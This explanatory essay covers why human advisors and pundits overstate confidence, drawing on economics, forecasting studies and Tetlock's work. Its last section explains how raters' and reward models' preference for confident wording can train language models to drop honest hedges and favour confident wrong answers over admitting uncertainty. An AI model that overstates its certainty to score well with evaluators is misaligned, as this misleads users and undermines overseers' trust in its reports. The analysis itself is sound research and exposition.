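An advisor's reward for honesty also depends on what his rivals say. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) ran experiments in which advisors tried to sell their advice. Advisors competed with other sellers in the first experiment and were each paired with one customer in the second. They were overconfident in both, which helped them sell, but competition made their overconfidence worse.

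Moore described what appears to be the same research at a conference in 2009. Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* relays a *New Scientist* report of the procedure. Volunteers earned cash for correctly guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. Before buying, they could see how confident each advisor was but not which weights the advisor had chosen. *Our Tendency to Believe Confident People Over Cautious People* (Frauenfelder, 2009) adds that some advisors spread their probabilities over several weight ranges, while the more confident ones gave a single range.

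The more confident advisors found more buyers from the start, and the advice became more precise as the game went on. According to Frauenfelder, cautious advisors began to imitate the confident ones, which made their advice more precise but no more accurate. In the later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisors who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this.

The escalation disappeared when buyers chose only whether to buy from a single advisor. An advisor with no rivals only has to persuade the buyer that his advice is better than nothing, and an honest spread of probabilities may be enough for that. With three rivals, he also has to look better than they do. In terms of the model, competition lowers $b$, and lowers it further each time a rival gives a narrower range. Once all the advisors have narrowed their ranges, none has an advantage, but anyone who goes back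 to an honest range loses buyers.

In a third experiment, Radzevick and Moore let the advisors differ in quality, and competition still drove overconfidence. One might have expected good advisors not to need to compete on confidence, because buyers would notice their better records.

Confidence played an unusually large role in this design because buyers could not see the estimates before they paid. Clients of real advisors often can't see the advice before paying either, since an advisor who gave away his forecast would have nothing left to sell. But they can usually consider references, credentials or a friend's recommendation as well as the advisor's confidence.

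Competition can also lead forecasters to exaggerate even when they have no buyers to impress. According to a summary by the investment writer Steve LeCompte, Lichtendahl and Winkler showed in a 2007 theoretical paper that forecasters should state extreme probabilities when their reward depends on how they do relative to others.

A contest between two forecasters shows why. Both believe an event is 70% likely, and the one with the better Brier score wins a prize. If both say 70%, they tie, and each has an even chance of the prize. If one says 80% instead, he wins whenever the event happens, so his chance rises to 70%. The other can then win more often by saying 90%, and so on towards certainty. Honest forecasts give the best expected Brier score, but exaggerating often gives a better chance of coming first.

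### Reporting to look well informed

An expert with no sale to make or prize to win may still misreport because he wants people to think he has good information. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, proved that such an expert usually won't tell the truth, even if everyone will later see what happened. "Cheap talk" is economists' term for messages that don't directly affect the sender's payoff.

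In their model, an expert gets private information about some outcome. Better experts get more reliable information, but at first the expert doesn't know how good he is. He makes a report, and an evaluator later compares it with the actual outcome and revises her opinion of his ability. He wants that opinion to be as high as possible.

The simplest case has two possible outcomes. Suppose an analyst studies whether a company will meet its profit target. Everyone already thinks there is an 80% chance that it will. The analyst's research, which predicts the right outcome 70% of the time, predicts a miss.

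Of 100 such companies, 80 will meet their targets, and his research will wrongly point to a miss for 24 of them. The other 20 will fall short, and his research will correctly point to a miss for 14. So when his research points to a miss, the company still has a 24 in 38 chance (about 63%) of meeting its target. If investors take his reports as honest, he looks better when his report matches the outcome. He should therefore predict that the company will meet its target, as he would have if his research had been favourable.

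An investor who understands this learns nothing from the analyst, even though his research should have lowered her estimate from 80% to 63%. He would report honestly only if the initial chance were between 30% and 70%, because his research would then determine which outcome was more likely.

Honesty is even harder to sustain when the information can take any value on a continuous scale, such as a profit estimate in dollars. The analyst can then shade his report slightly, whereas with only two outcomes his one possible lie is a large one that often isn't worth telling. Honesty is his best policy only if reporting his true estimate maximizes his expected reputation, whatever that estimate is. A small change in what investors expected beforehand is enough to make a different report better for him. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that this condition fails for almost every combination of prior beliefs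 and ways of valuing reputation.

They found a few special cases in which experts still report honestly. In one, the expert's information is either exactly right or pure noise, so he has no chance of being exactly right if he reports anything other than what it indicates.

Experts often lie by shading their reports towards what people already expect, the opposite of what research on overconfidence would suggest. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's main examples, the expert does this because an extreme forecast is more likely to look like the result of bad information. Wanting to look well informed can therefore make an expert hide an unusual finding, as the analyst did.

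An expert can be tempted to exaggerate if he knows how good he is and the evaluator expects him to report his overall conclusion. Suppose investors expect a profit of $100 million, and an analyst's research indicates $120 million. If his research deserves as much weight as the prior expectation, he should forecast $110 million. A better analyst, whose research deserves three times as much weight as the prior expectation, should forecast $115 million. Better analysts depart further from the consensus on average, so the first analyst is tempted to forecast $115 million too. Ottaviani and Sørensen proved that this incentive exists when prior beliefs and errors follow normal distributions.

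Rational evaluators would expect such exaggeration and discount it. In equilibrium, where each side correctly anticipates the other, experts can't systematically mislead evaluators. But evaluators also can't recover an expert's exact information, and may learn only whether his estimate is above or below the consensus. The expert's average reputation stays the same, so he doesn't gain either, at least if he values reputation in proportion to his perceived ability. In the weight-guessing market, however, buyers discounted confidence too little, so advisors did profit from exaggerating.

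Ottaviani and Sørensen also reached a different conclusion about competition. Adding rivals changed nothing in their model, as long as the experts' errors were independent and their pay took a certain standard form, which excludes markets where the expert with the highest expected ability gets all the business. The experiments, in which each buyer chose only one of four advisors, were much closer to such a market, so they don't really conflict with the theory.

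### When experts admit they don't know

Consultants rarely admit that they don't know an answer. Backus and Little (2018), in *I Don't Know*, quote the basketball executive Daryl Morey on why. When he interviewed for a job at McKinsey, the consulting firm told him that he wasn't certain enough in his opinions. He replied that this was because he wasn't certain, and the firm explained that clients paying half a million dollars a year expect certainty.

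In Backus and Little's model, an expert may not know the answer to a question either because the expert is incompetent or because the available evidence can't answer it. A competent expert learns the answer if the question is answerable, and otherwise learns that it isn't. An incompetent expert learns neither the answer nor whether the question is answerable. Both types want the evaluator to think they are competent.

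Suppose half of all experts are competent, 40% of questions are answerable, and each question has two possible answers, one of which is right 60% of the time. Of 100 experts, 20 are competent and get an answerable question, so they know the answer. Another 30 are competent but get an unanswerable question, and 50 are incompetent. If all 80 who don't know the answer admit it, the evaluator will put the chance that each is competent at 30 in 80, or 37.5%.

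An expert who doesn't know the answer can do better by guessing than by admitting it. If he picks the likelier answer, he is right 60% of the time, and the evaluator then takes him for one of the experts who knew, which raises his reputation to 100%. If he is wrong, she concludes only that he didn't know, so his reputation is 37.5%, the same as if he had admitted it. His expected reputation from guessing is therefore 60% + 40% × 37.5%, or 75%. Because a wrong guess leaves him no worse off, checking his prediction doesn't deter him from guessing.

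This result depends on how harshly the evaluator can judge a wrong guess. An evaluator who took every wrong guess as proof of incompetence could sometimes keep experts honest, but Backus and Little rule out that inference. When a question is unanswerable, a competent expert knows no more about the answer than an incompetent one, and if the evaluator checks only the prediction, both face the same incentives. The evaluator therefore has no good reason to think the incompetent expert is more likely to guess.

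The evaluator can break this tie by also learning whether the question was answerable. If an expert confidently answers a question that nobody could have answered, she knows he was bluffing, even if he happened to be right. If he says "I don't know" to such a question, her estimate of his competence stays at the original 50%. If he says it about an answerable question, she knows he is incompetent.

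| What the evaluator later learns | Expert who doesn't know the answer | Expected reputation if he admits it | Expected reputation if he guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | Competent or incompetent | 37.5% | 75% |
| The right answer and whether the question was answerable | Competent | 50% | 0% |
| The right answer and whether the question was answerable | Incompetent | 30% | 24% |

The competent expert now has a strong reason to admit ignorance, because he knows that the question is unanswerable and that a guess would expose him. If the incompetent expert, who can't tell whether the question is answerable, admits ignorance, his reputation is 50% when it turns out to be unanswerable. That happens 60% of the time, so his expected reputation is 30%. A guess succeeds only if the question was answerable and he picks the right answer, which happens 24% of the time. The incompetent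 expert therefore also does better by admitting ignorance, but only because most questions here are unanswerable. If more than about 45% were answerable, he would sometimes bluff, though the competent expert would still be honest.

If experts care at least slightly about the client making a good decision, an evaluator may be able to make competent experts honest by learning only whether the question was answerable, without learning the right answer. But incompetent experts are then more tempted to bluff, because nobody will catch a wrong answer to an answerable question.

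A client can ask other experts whether the available evidence could have settled a question, without asking them to answer it. Backus and Little suggest that this is a reason to have experts manage other experts. Later events can also indicate whether a question was answerable. An extremely close election, for example, suggests that nobody could have been sure who would win.

Checking every prediction would deter overconfidence in the starting case of the simple model, but in Backus and Little's model it never leads the expert to admit ignorance. The models differ in how much a confident error damages the advisor's reputation. Backus and Little's expert falls only to the reputation he would have had after an honest admission. In the simple model, that makes $L$ equal to $1-b$ and the threshold equal to $1/(1-p)$, which is above 100% unless the advisor is always wrong. Mock jurors, however,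 punished confident errors more than hesitant ones, so a confident error can damage an advisor's reputation more than Backus and Little assume, and checking predictions has some value where it does.

### How much honesty costs the advisor

Gaertig and Simmons's experiments on uncertain advice challenge a different assumption, that $b$ is well below 1. Chicago Booth Review quotes their conclusion that advisors benefit from a confident manner "but not from communicating false certainty". If clients value realistic uncertainty as much as certainty, $b$ is 1 and the threshold is zero, so overstating wouldn't benefit the advisor even if nobody ever checked. In Gaertig and Simmons's (2023) experiments, adding a range to a best guess usually made people more likely to follow it, which would put $b$ slightly above 1.

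This is a strong argument against making a flat prediction, but a weaker one for an advisor whose rivals give narrower ranges or more extreme probabilities. Having a choice of advisors doesn't by itself explain why buyers in the weight-guessing market favoured confidence, since most of Gaertig and Simmons's participants still preferred uncertain advice when they chose between two advisors. It may matter more that those participants could read the advice before choosing, while the buyers could not see the estimates until they had paid.

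The value of $b$ also depends on the audience. The reflective listeners whom Palmeira and Heath studied seem to consider how sure anyone could be, much as Backus and Little's evaluator considers whether the question was answerable. An advisor to such listeners has little reason to exaggerate confidence about an unpredictable event.

Rearranging the inequality shows how close to 1 $b$ has to be. Honesty pays at least as well as certainty when

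$$b \geq 1 - (1-p)dL$$

For the advisor who is right 60% of the time and loses 2 for each discovered error, $b$ has to be at least 0.6 if clients check half of his claims and at least 0.92 if they check only 10%. So when clients rarely check, a fairly small preference for certainty makes overstating pay.

Advisors act on what they think clients want, and they may be wrong. In *Pseudo-Precision?*, Hayward and Fitza (2017) argue that company leaders give more precise earnings forecasts after serious setbacks to convey authority and control. Leaders who believe this works will keep doing it, even if investors would have trusted an honest range just as much.

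## Whether famous forecasters are more accurate

Experts who make predictions on television or in newspapers compete for attention as well as clients. In *The problem with punditry*, Tetlock describes two views of how this competition affects accuracy. Optimists think editors and producers drop experts with bad records, so a pundit who is still on television is probably a good forecaster. Sceptics think the media care more about catering to popular prejudices than about reasoned debate, so famous experts might even be less accurate than obscure ones.

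The optimistic view assumes that someone tracks forecasters' accuracy, and for a long time almost no one did. Telling skill from luck also takes a long record. Suppose one pundit is right on 60% of even-odds questions and another is guessing. An editor would need nearly 200 forecasts from the better pundit to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test, far more than the dozen predictions the editor might remember from a columnist.

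### Tetlock's study of 284 experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from experts for almost 20 years, beginning in the mid-1980s, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience in their field. Tetlock guaranteed them anonymity, so the study measured what they thought privately.

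Metaxas and Leigh (2013), in *The Predictive Power of Political Pundits*, give the total as 27,450 judgments, while other accounts give 82,361 predictions. The second figure is almost exactly three times the first, presumably because each judgment usually covered three possible outcomes. For example, an expert might be asked whether a country's economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert would rate each outcome from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10.

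Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and on "discrimination", his term for resolution. He compared them with an imaginary chimp that gives each of three possible outcomes a one-third chance. Exactly one of the three happens each time, so the chimp is perfectly calibrated, but it has no resolution. The experts had better resolution than the chimp but worse calibration, and did slightly better overall.

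The experts scored worse on calibration because they were overconfident. Tetlock said in an interview with Shrink Rap Radio that events they considered 90% likely happened about 70% of the time, and those they considered 70% likely about 50% of the time. Iowa City Public Library's *Superforecasting*, a review of his later book, reports that about 15% of the events they gave little or no chance happened, while about 27% of their "sure things" did not.

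Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* lists combined scores for the experts and several alternatives. Higher scores are better, and the experts' average is zero.

| Forecaster or method | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Sophisticated statistical models | 0.07 |
| Cautious extrapolation from each case's past | 0.035 |
| Aggressive extrapolation from each case's past | 0.025 |
| Human experts | 0 |
| Chimp | −0.01 |
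| Recent base rates, narrower version | −0.025 |
| Recent base rates, broader version | −0.045 |

The common claim that simple algorithms beat Tetlock's experts is true of those that extrapolated from each case's own past. Algorithms that relied only on how often each type of outcome had recently occurred did worse than the experts, and worse than assigning every possible outcome the same probability.

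Tetlock also had experts make forecasts outside their own fields. They did about as well as the specialists, which suggests that a little knowledge of a subject helps a forecaster but that a lot adds almost nothing. These non-specialists were still sophisticated professionals, however. A group of Berkeley undergraduates, the study's nearest equivalent to the general public, did far worse than the experts. The results therefore don't support Colvin's conclusion, in his *Fortune* column *Ditch the 'Experts'*, that his readers' judgment was as good as any expert's.

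RealClearWire's *Trust the Experts* (2025) misreports the result, describing the questions as yes-or-no and the experts as slightly less accurate than a coin toss. The questions had three possible outcomes, so chance was one in three, and the experts did slightly better than that.

### Fame, accuracy and overconfidence

Tetlock measured experts' fame by counting the Google hits for their names. This is a rough measure, since a hit can come from a university web page as easily as from a television appearance. Google was founded in 1998, so the count also can't measure how well known an expert was when he made a forecast in the 1980s.

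Tetlock's research suggests that famous experts were no more accurate than obscure ones, but it is weak evidence that they were less accurate. Overcoming Bias reports that fame had the strongest link with accuracy of all the background characteristics Tetlock examined, including education, experience and access to classified information. But the link was mild, and none of these characteristics had a statistically significant one. Colvin's summary, "More famous = less accurate," therefore overstates the evidence, as do Begley's *Why Pundits Get Things Wrong* and Gardner's *Clear, confident and wrong*, which say much the same.

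There is better evidence that famous experts were more overconfident. LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review, *Expert Political Judgment*, reports a positive correlation between overconfidence and media prominence. Menand's *Everybody's an Expert* quotes Tetlock as saying that experts in demand were more overconfident than their less prominent colleagues.

A famous expert can be more overconfident than an obscure one but right just as often, like Bill compared with Ann. Tetlock's scores would still rank the famous expert lower because they include calibration. So even if famous experts do score slightly worse, they may know just as much about what will happen but exaggerate their confidence.

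### Experts with one big idea

Thinking style separated good forecasters from bad ones better than any other characteristic. Tetlock borrowed two labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin to describe it. "Hedgehogs" know one big thing, such as Marxism or the power of free markets, and apply it everywhere. "Foxes" know many little things, draw on several traditions and accept that the evidence may conflict. On the combined scale, foxes scored 0.015 and hedgehogs scored −0.025, which was worse than chance.

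Foxes were more willing to change their minds. LeCompte reports that when a forecast failed, foxes revised their beliefs by 59% of the amount that probability theory required, given what they had said beforehand, while hedgehogs revised theirs by only 19%. Hedgehogs learned better from success, revising their beliefs by 80% of the required amount when their forecasts came true, compared with 60% for foxes.

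Tetlock explains the link with fame by saying that hedgehogs make better television. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he imagined a producer choosing between two guests. One confidently predicts a fundamentalist coup in Saudi Arabia within a couple of years. The other describes what makes the country unstable and what holds it together, then concludes that probably not much will change. The producer picks the first guest, even though countries usually don't change much.

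According to a passage from the book reproduced in Stafforini's *quotes balance foxes and hedgehogs*, experts who tended to argue "on the one hand" and "on the other" were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less in the limelight (0.28). If both variables are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.28 means that the better known of two randomly chosen experts is the less balanced thinker about 59% of the time.

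If this tendency were the only connection between fame and overconfidence, multiplying the two correlations would give a correlation between them of about 0.10, and the better-known of two experts would be the more overconfident one only about 53% of the time. Thinking style may therefore explain a real but small part of the link. Tetlock also thought that causation ran both ways, since overconfident experts are more quotable and may be keener to get attention.

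The most extreme forecasters had very poor records. Tetlock reports that "boomsters", who expected great improvements in markets and world politics, gave an average probability of about 65% to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time. "Doomsters" gave about 70% to bleak scenarios that came true 12% of the time. Such forecasters seldom faced consequences for their mistakes. They could say that the event was still coming, that it had nearly happened, or that overestimating a danger was the right mistake to make.

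Bold forecasters also have memorable successes. Tetlock told WNYC Studios that hedgehogs would be overrepresented on any list of the most far-sighted predictions of the past 50 years. Winston Churchill recognised the threat from Nazi Germany as early as 1933, but he was just as adamant that India should not govern itself, and he once compared Gandhi to Hitler. An audience that remembers only his successes will overrate him. Tetlock tried giving hedgehogs extra credit for being right about extreme predictions, but no reasonable amount of credit made up for their failures.

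Hedgehogs may be more useful as a group than individually. Collins notes that the average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of all the foxes', because hedgehogs with opposite ideologies made opposite mistakes. Television producers like to pit a liberal hedgehog against a conservative one. A viewer might do fairly well by averaging their forecasts, but loses that benefit by believing whichever guest sounds surer.

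### Scoring pundits' public forecasts

Tetlock's experts answered his questions in private, but a 2011 study by five students at Hamilton College in New York State scored predictions that pundits and politicians had made in public. For *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air*, Donaldson, Doubleday and colleagues drew a random sample from the most widely read American columnists and the most frequent guests on three Sunday talk shows. The final sample had 26 people, and the study covered September 2007 to December 2008. It included 472 predictions, according to a post of the same title by the blogger hmelman (2012).

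The students rated the wording of each prediction from 1 ("will not happen") to 5 ("will happen"), counting a 3 as a hedge, and then checked the predictions against what had happened. Six of the 26 forecasters did significantly better than a coin toss, four did significantly worse, and the other 16 had made too few predictions to tell. The economist Paul Krugman got 15 of 17 right, and the columnist Cal Thomas got 1 of 15.

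Hamilton College's press release, *Pundits as Accurate as Coin Toss According to Study*, presented this result as showing that anyone could match most of the pundits by flipping a coin. But a good forecaster may have a record too short to distinguish from a coin toss. The statistical test also counted hedges as misses. David Brooks, a *New York Times* columnist, had 13 predictions right, 2 wrong and 4 hedged, and the test classed him as undetermined. Sam Donaldson, a television journalist, had 7 right, 9 wrong and 9 hedged. The test rated him significantly worse than a coin, although his definite predictions were split almost evenly between right and wrong.

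A coin toss is also a poor benchmark for predictions that vary widely in difficulty. One successful prediction, for example, was that the United States would have a huge number of troops in Iraq for a long time. Some of the speakers weren't really trying to forecast. Senator Lindsey Graham, a close ally of the presidential candidate John McCain, got 27 of 41 predictions wrong, partly because he repeatedly predicted, in different words, that McCain would win. Liberals scored better than conservatives in a year when Democrats won, but they still did so after the students removed predictions about the November election.

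The people in the sample seldom expressed uncertainty, and said that something "will" or "won't" happen far more often than that it "probably" would or wouldn't. Politicians and longer-serving journalists were especially likely to say "will" or "won't". Donaldson and colleagues suggest that some speakers may simply have wanted to sound sure of themselves.

Metaxas and Leigh searched transcripts of about 32 hours of two Australian political programmes from the three months before the 2007 and 2010 elections. They found only 20 predictions that could have been proved wrong, and judged 13 of them correct. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 13% of the time. Six of the 20 predictions were guesses about when the prime minister would call the election.

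Most of the Australian pundits had qualified their predictions so heavily that nothing could refute them. This is a serious problem for scoring pundits, because those who commit themselves may differ from those who don't. The qualifications also protect pundits, as a confident manner protected Tenney and colleagues' candidates, because a pundit can sound authoritative without making a claim that could be held against him.

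Neither study tests whether famous forecasters are more accurate than obscure ones on the same questions, because both included only people who were already prominent enough to appear in the media.

### Confidence and followers on Twitter

Smith and Wooten (2013), in *Pundits*, made that comparison. They chose sport because games have clear results on known dates, and Twitter because both amateurs and professionals make predictions there. Starting a week before the 2012 baseball playoffs, they collected more than a billion tweets that mentioned the teams or their cities, then used software to pick out 1.6 million predictions.

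They counted a tweet as confident if its wording was strong, such as saying that one team would "destroy" another rather than "beat" it. They classed people who claimed sports expertise as professionals if Twitter had verified their accounts, which it did for well-known people, and as amateurs otherwise. They then estimated how accuracy and confidence were each related to an account's number of followers, after adjusting for its age, tweeting frequency and engagement with other users. Science 2.0 gives the average accuracy and confidence of each group.

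| | Professionals | Amateurs |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that were right | 47% | 45% |
| Average confidence score | 0.480 | 0.313 |
| Extra followers associated with perfect accuracy | 3.5% | 7% |
| Extra followers associated with constant confidence | almost 17% | almost 20% |

The well-known tipsters were barely more accurate than the others but much more confident, which fits Tetlock's findings. Among professionals, constant confidence was associated with about five times as many extra followers as perfect accuracy, and among amateurs with about three times as many. Smith and Wooten argue that the amateurs' results show what the public wants, because amateurs have no network or newspaper telling them to sound sure.

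The results don't prove that confidence attracts followers. Smith and Wooten measured confidence over a few weeks, but people gain followers over years, so people with popular accounts may have become bolder because they already had an audience. Readers may also find "destroy" more entertaining than "beat" without thinking the writer knows more.

The small reward for accuracy is also hard to interpret. The playoffs last only a few dozen games, and a typical account predicts only some of them. The broadcaster Mike Greenberg's verified account posted 13 predictions, of which 15% were right. With so few predictions, luck accounts for much of the difference in accuracy between tipsters, so followers who ignored that difference would not be making much of a mistake.

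### Stock-market commentators

People who follow financial advice can lose money on it, so accuracy should matter more to them. But a prediction about a share price often has no deadline, so a commentator can say that investors haven't waited long enough. A famous commentator can also move the price. Smith and Wooten describe a popular strategy of buying shares that the television host Jim Cramer recommends, to profit from a small overnight rise, and then betting that they will fall back. Scoring Cramer on the next day's prices would therefore measure the effect of his audience's buying as well as his judgment.

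Cramer's best-known mistake was telling viewers in 2008 that the investment bank Bear Stearns was fine, a week before it collapsed. One mistake is weak evidence of his overall record. LeCompte's website, CXO Advisory, graded public forecasts of the American stock market by 68 commentators and found them right about 47% of the time. Smith and Wooten add that, according to the website Pundit Tracker, some of the most famous pundits are among the worst performers. Such lists can show that prominent commentators are often wrong, but showing that famous commentators are less accurate than others would require including unknown commentators who made similarly difficult predictions over the same period.

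### Hard questions and other objections

Interviewers may ask famous people harder questions, which could distort scores based on television appearances, where the host picks the subject. This explains Tetlock's results less convincingly, because he wrote the questions. LeCompte reports that adjusting for difficulty raised hedgehogs' and foxes' scores alike, so hedgehogs did not catch up.

The economist Bryan Caplan objected in Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock* (2005) that Tetlock had asked only hard, controversial questions, which made experts' forecasts look closer to random guesses than they are. The answer format also favored random guessing, because it ruled out absurd answers such as economic growth of a million per cent. This is a good reason not to conclude that expertise is worthless, but it has less bearing on fame, since easier questions would probably have raised the scores of both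 famous and obscure experts.

Others have argued that the study was unfair to hedgehogs. Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedeghogs* (2011) concedes hedgehogs may be more accurate in ways that Tetlock's data missed. But the essay calls it a bit suspicious that two scholars who defended hedgehogs showed no interest in helping design a better test or taking part in one.

It may also be a mistake to judge pundits by their forecasts. Tetlock himself says that political experts are very good at asking insightful questions, imagining possible futures and sketching options. A guest who is wrong about whether a government will fall can still teach viewers a lot about why it might. Problems arise when experts present an explanation as a forecast and the audience takes their confidence as a sign that it will come true.

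Tetlock proposes publishing pundits' scores, as people already do for weather forecasters and increasingly for stock-market analysts. He expects audiences would read more accurate pundits if they could identify them, and pundits would become humbler in response. But public scores don't always have this effect. Moore notes that television programmes kept featuring the commentator Pat Buchanan after Pundit Tracker gave him a D for accuracy. Buyers in the weight-guessing market also kept favouring confident advisors, even as they learned to avoid those who had been wrong.

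People can pick accurate forecasters by using their scores, as the organisers of the political forecasting tournaments did when they chose superforecasters. The public occasionally does this too. The statistician Nate Silver became famous largely because of his accuracy. In 2008 he correctly predicted the presidential winner in 49 of the 50 states and the winner of all 35 Senate races, so audiences could check 85 forecasts after a single election.

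## How evaluators' preference for confidence enters AI training

Developers train language models to give answers that evaluators prefer. This training changes the advisor itself, whereas a television producer who likes confident guests can only choose among existing experts. If evaluators favour confident wording whether or not an answer is right, training can make the model sound surer without making it more accurate.

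For evaluators' preference for confidence to reach a language model, raters have to favour confident wording, the system trained on their choices has to learn that preference, and training has to pass it on to the model. The second step has the most direct evidence. The evidence on human raters is thinner, and experiments on the finished models have had mixed results.

### From a rater's choice to a model's wording

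Developers begin by training a model to predict the next word in a very large collection of text, which gives them a base model. They usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Then comes preference training, often known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a rater picks the better one.
2. Developers train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, to predict which answer raters will pick.
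3. They adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

Reward models typically rely on the Bradley–Terry formula. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose raters see the same answer in two versions, one plain and one that begins "I'm not sure, but", and pick the plain version 70% of the time. The formula fits that rate when the plain version scores $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85, higher than the hedged one. If the gap is the same for right and wrong answers, the language model raises its score by about 0.85 by dropping the hedge, whether its answer has a 95% or a 30% chance of being right.

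Training rewards honest hedging only if the score gap between plain and hedged answers depends on whether the answer is correct. Suppose plain wording adds 0.85 to the score of a right answer and subtracts 0.85 from the score of a wrong one. Plain wording then raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. If the penalty for a wrong answer were three times as large, the threshold would be 75%.

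Raters can teach a reward model to favor hedging on wrong answers only if they notice the errors. Suppose they pick the unhedged version of a wrong answer over the hedged one 70% of the time when they miss the error and 20% of the time when they catch it. They would have to catch more than 40% of the errors to pick the hedged version more than half the time. Similarly, clients who seldom check an advisor's claims may catch too few errors to favor hedging over confidence when he is wrong.

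Even a mild preference among raters can have a large effect, because training pushes the model towards whatever scores highest. In theory, a fully trained model multiplies its original odds of using the plain version by $e^{0.85/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. If the model started out using each version half the time, it would use the plain one 70% of the time with $\beta$ at 1, matching the raters' preference. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the odds in favour of the plain version would be about 4,800 to 1. Real training runs may stop well short of this limit. The same mathematics applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the language model on raters' choices without a separate reward model.

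### Human raters

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for expressions of confidence in four datasets of paired answers used to train an open-source reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected answers and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95%, compared with 2.72%). The raters therefore slightly preferred plain statements to both hedges and expressions of certainty.

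In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text. If that means a split of about 54.5% to 45.5%, the reward gap is 0.18, far smaller than in the invented case. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a gap of that size could still move a model from even odds to about 6 to 1 in favor of plain text.

The wording may not have caused these choices, because the paired answers differed in other ways. Zhou and colleagues also tested nine models available in 2023, and the models' hedged answers were right 32% of the time, compared with 53% for answers that expressed certainty. If hedged answers in the preference data were also worse, raters would have rejected more of them even without noticing the hedges.

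In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or in a cautious and uncertain way. Crowdworkers then marked errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a sample. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors when an answer was assertive. They also reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in the models' ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer in the cautious answers.

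Another group of raters scored the answers for overall quality, and their scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed. As Hosking and colleagues acknowledge, an answer may seem assertive because it is good. The hidden instructions also changed more than tone, since the cautious answers tended to be shorter and 24% of them counted as refusals, compared with 3.5% of ordinary answers. The comparison of errors excluded refusals.

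In an earlier part of the study, refusing to answer lowered a response's quality score more than any other fault did, and much more than a factual error. A model trained on these scores would therefore score higher by giving a wrong answer than by declining to answer.

Raters probably rely on wording because checking facts takes effort. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reports that people comparing two answers tend to skip the later part, especially of the answer they reject. They are therefore likely to notice a hedge, which often comes in the first few words, but may miss an error further down. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that raters form some preferences on the spot, based on whatever stands out, so the same person might choose differently in another context.

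People who can check an answer seem to care much less about how it sounds, as the confidence heuristic would predict. In a small test in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), nine people judged whether answers were correct using a reference answer. Their verdicts were 87.3% accurate for both plain and confidently worded answers, and 87.0% accurate for hedged ones. But they were marking answers right or wrong, which is a different task from picking the answer they liked better.

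Hedging does not always make people think less of the speaker. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Kim and others in which language models' first-person hedges made users less confident in the answers and less willing to act on them. The users' own answers became more accurate, and they thought the model just as honest and competent. But Gaertig and Simmons's participants thought less of human advisors who began with "I am not sure, but". People may judge hesitancy more harshly in a human than in a machine.

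### Reward models

A reward model tested by Zhou and colleagues had a much stronger bias against hedges than the human choices it was trained on. It gave plain openings to an answer an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain openings and hedges predicts that raters would pick the plain opening 99.7% of the time. The exact figure means little because the model scored fragments such as "I think it's" with no answer attached. But the size of the gap still suggests that a reward model can exaggerate a slight preference in its training data.

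Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, isolated the effect of stated confidence by having reward models score two copies of the same answer, one with a high confidence rating (7 to 10 out of 10) and one with a low rating (0 to 3). The models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, whether the answer was good or bad. When a good answer had the low rating and a bad answer had the high one, the models picked the bad answer much more often than they had without ratings.

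The copies differed only in their confidence ratings, so this is direct evidence of a bias in the reward models. It is less clear that the bias came from human raters. Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets generally contain no confidence ratings, so the models can't have learned the bias from raters' reactions to such ratings. The models may have generalised from confident wording or treated a high number as a sign of quality.

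In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that the problem persists in newer reward models. They tested five, including the top model on a leading benchmark, with questions from four sets. Each answer came in a plain version and one that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A good evaluator would rank plain right answers first, then hedged right answers, hedged wrong answers and plain wrong answers. All five models significantly favoured plain wrong answers over hedged wrong ones.

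Hedging the right answer also reduced how often the models scored it above a wrong one, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On exam questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, the top-ranked model (Skywork-Llama-8B) scored a hedged right answer above a plain wrong one 46.3% of the time, slightly below chance.

Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models score hedged answers lower because they can identify the correct answer, which would make the hedge needless. They separated the questions each model got right from those it got wrong. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain version of the correct answer above the hedged version 99.7% of the time on questions it got right and 98.6% of the time on questions it got wrong. The gap between these figures is very close to the one in the invented case, where dropping the hedge was rewarded at every level of uncertainty.

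### Removing the bias from a reward model

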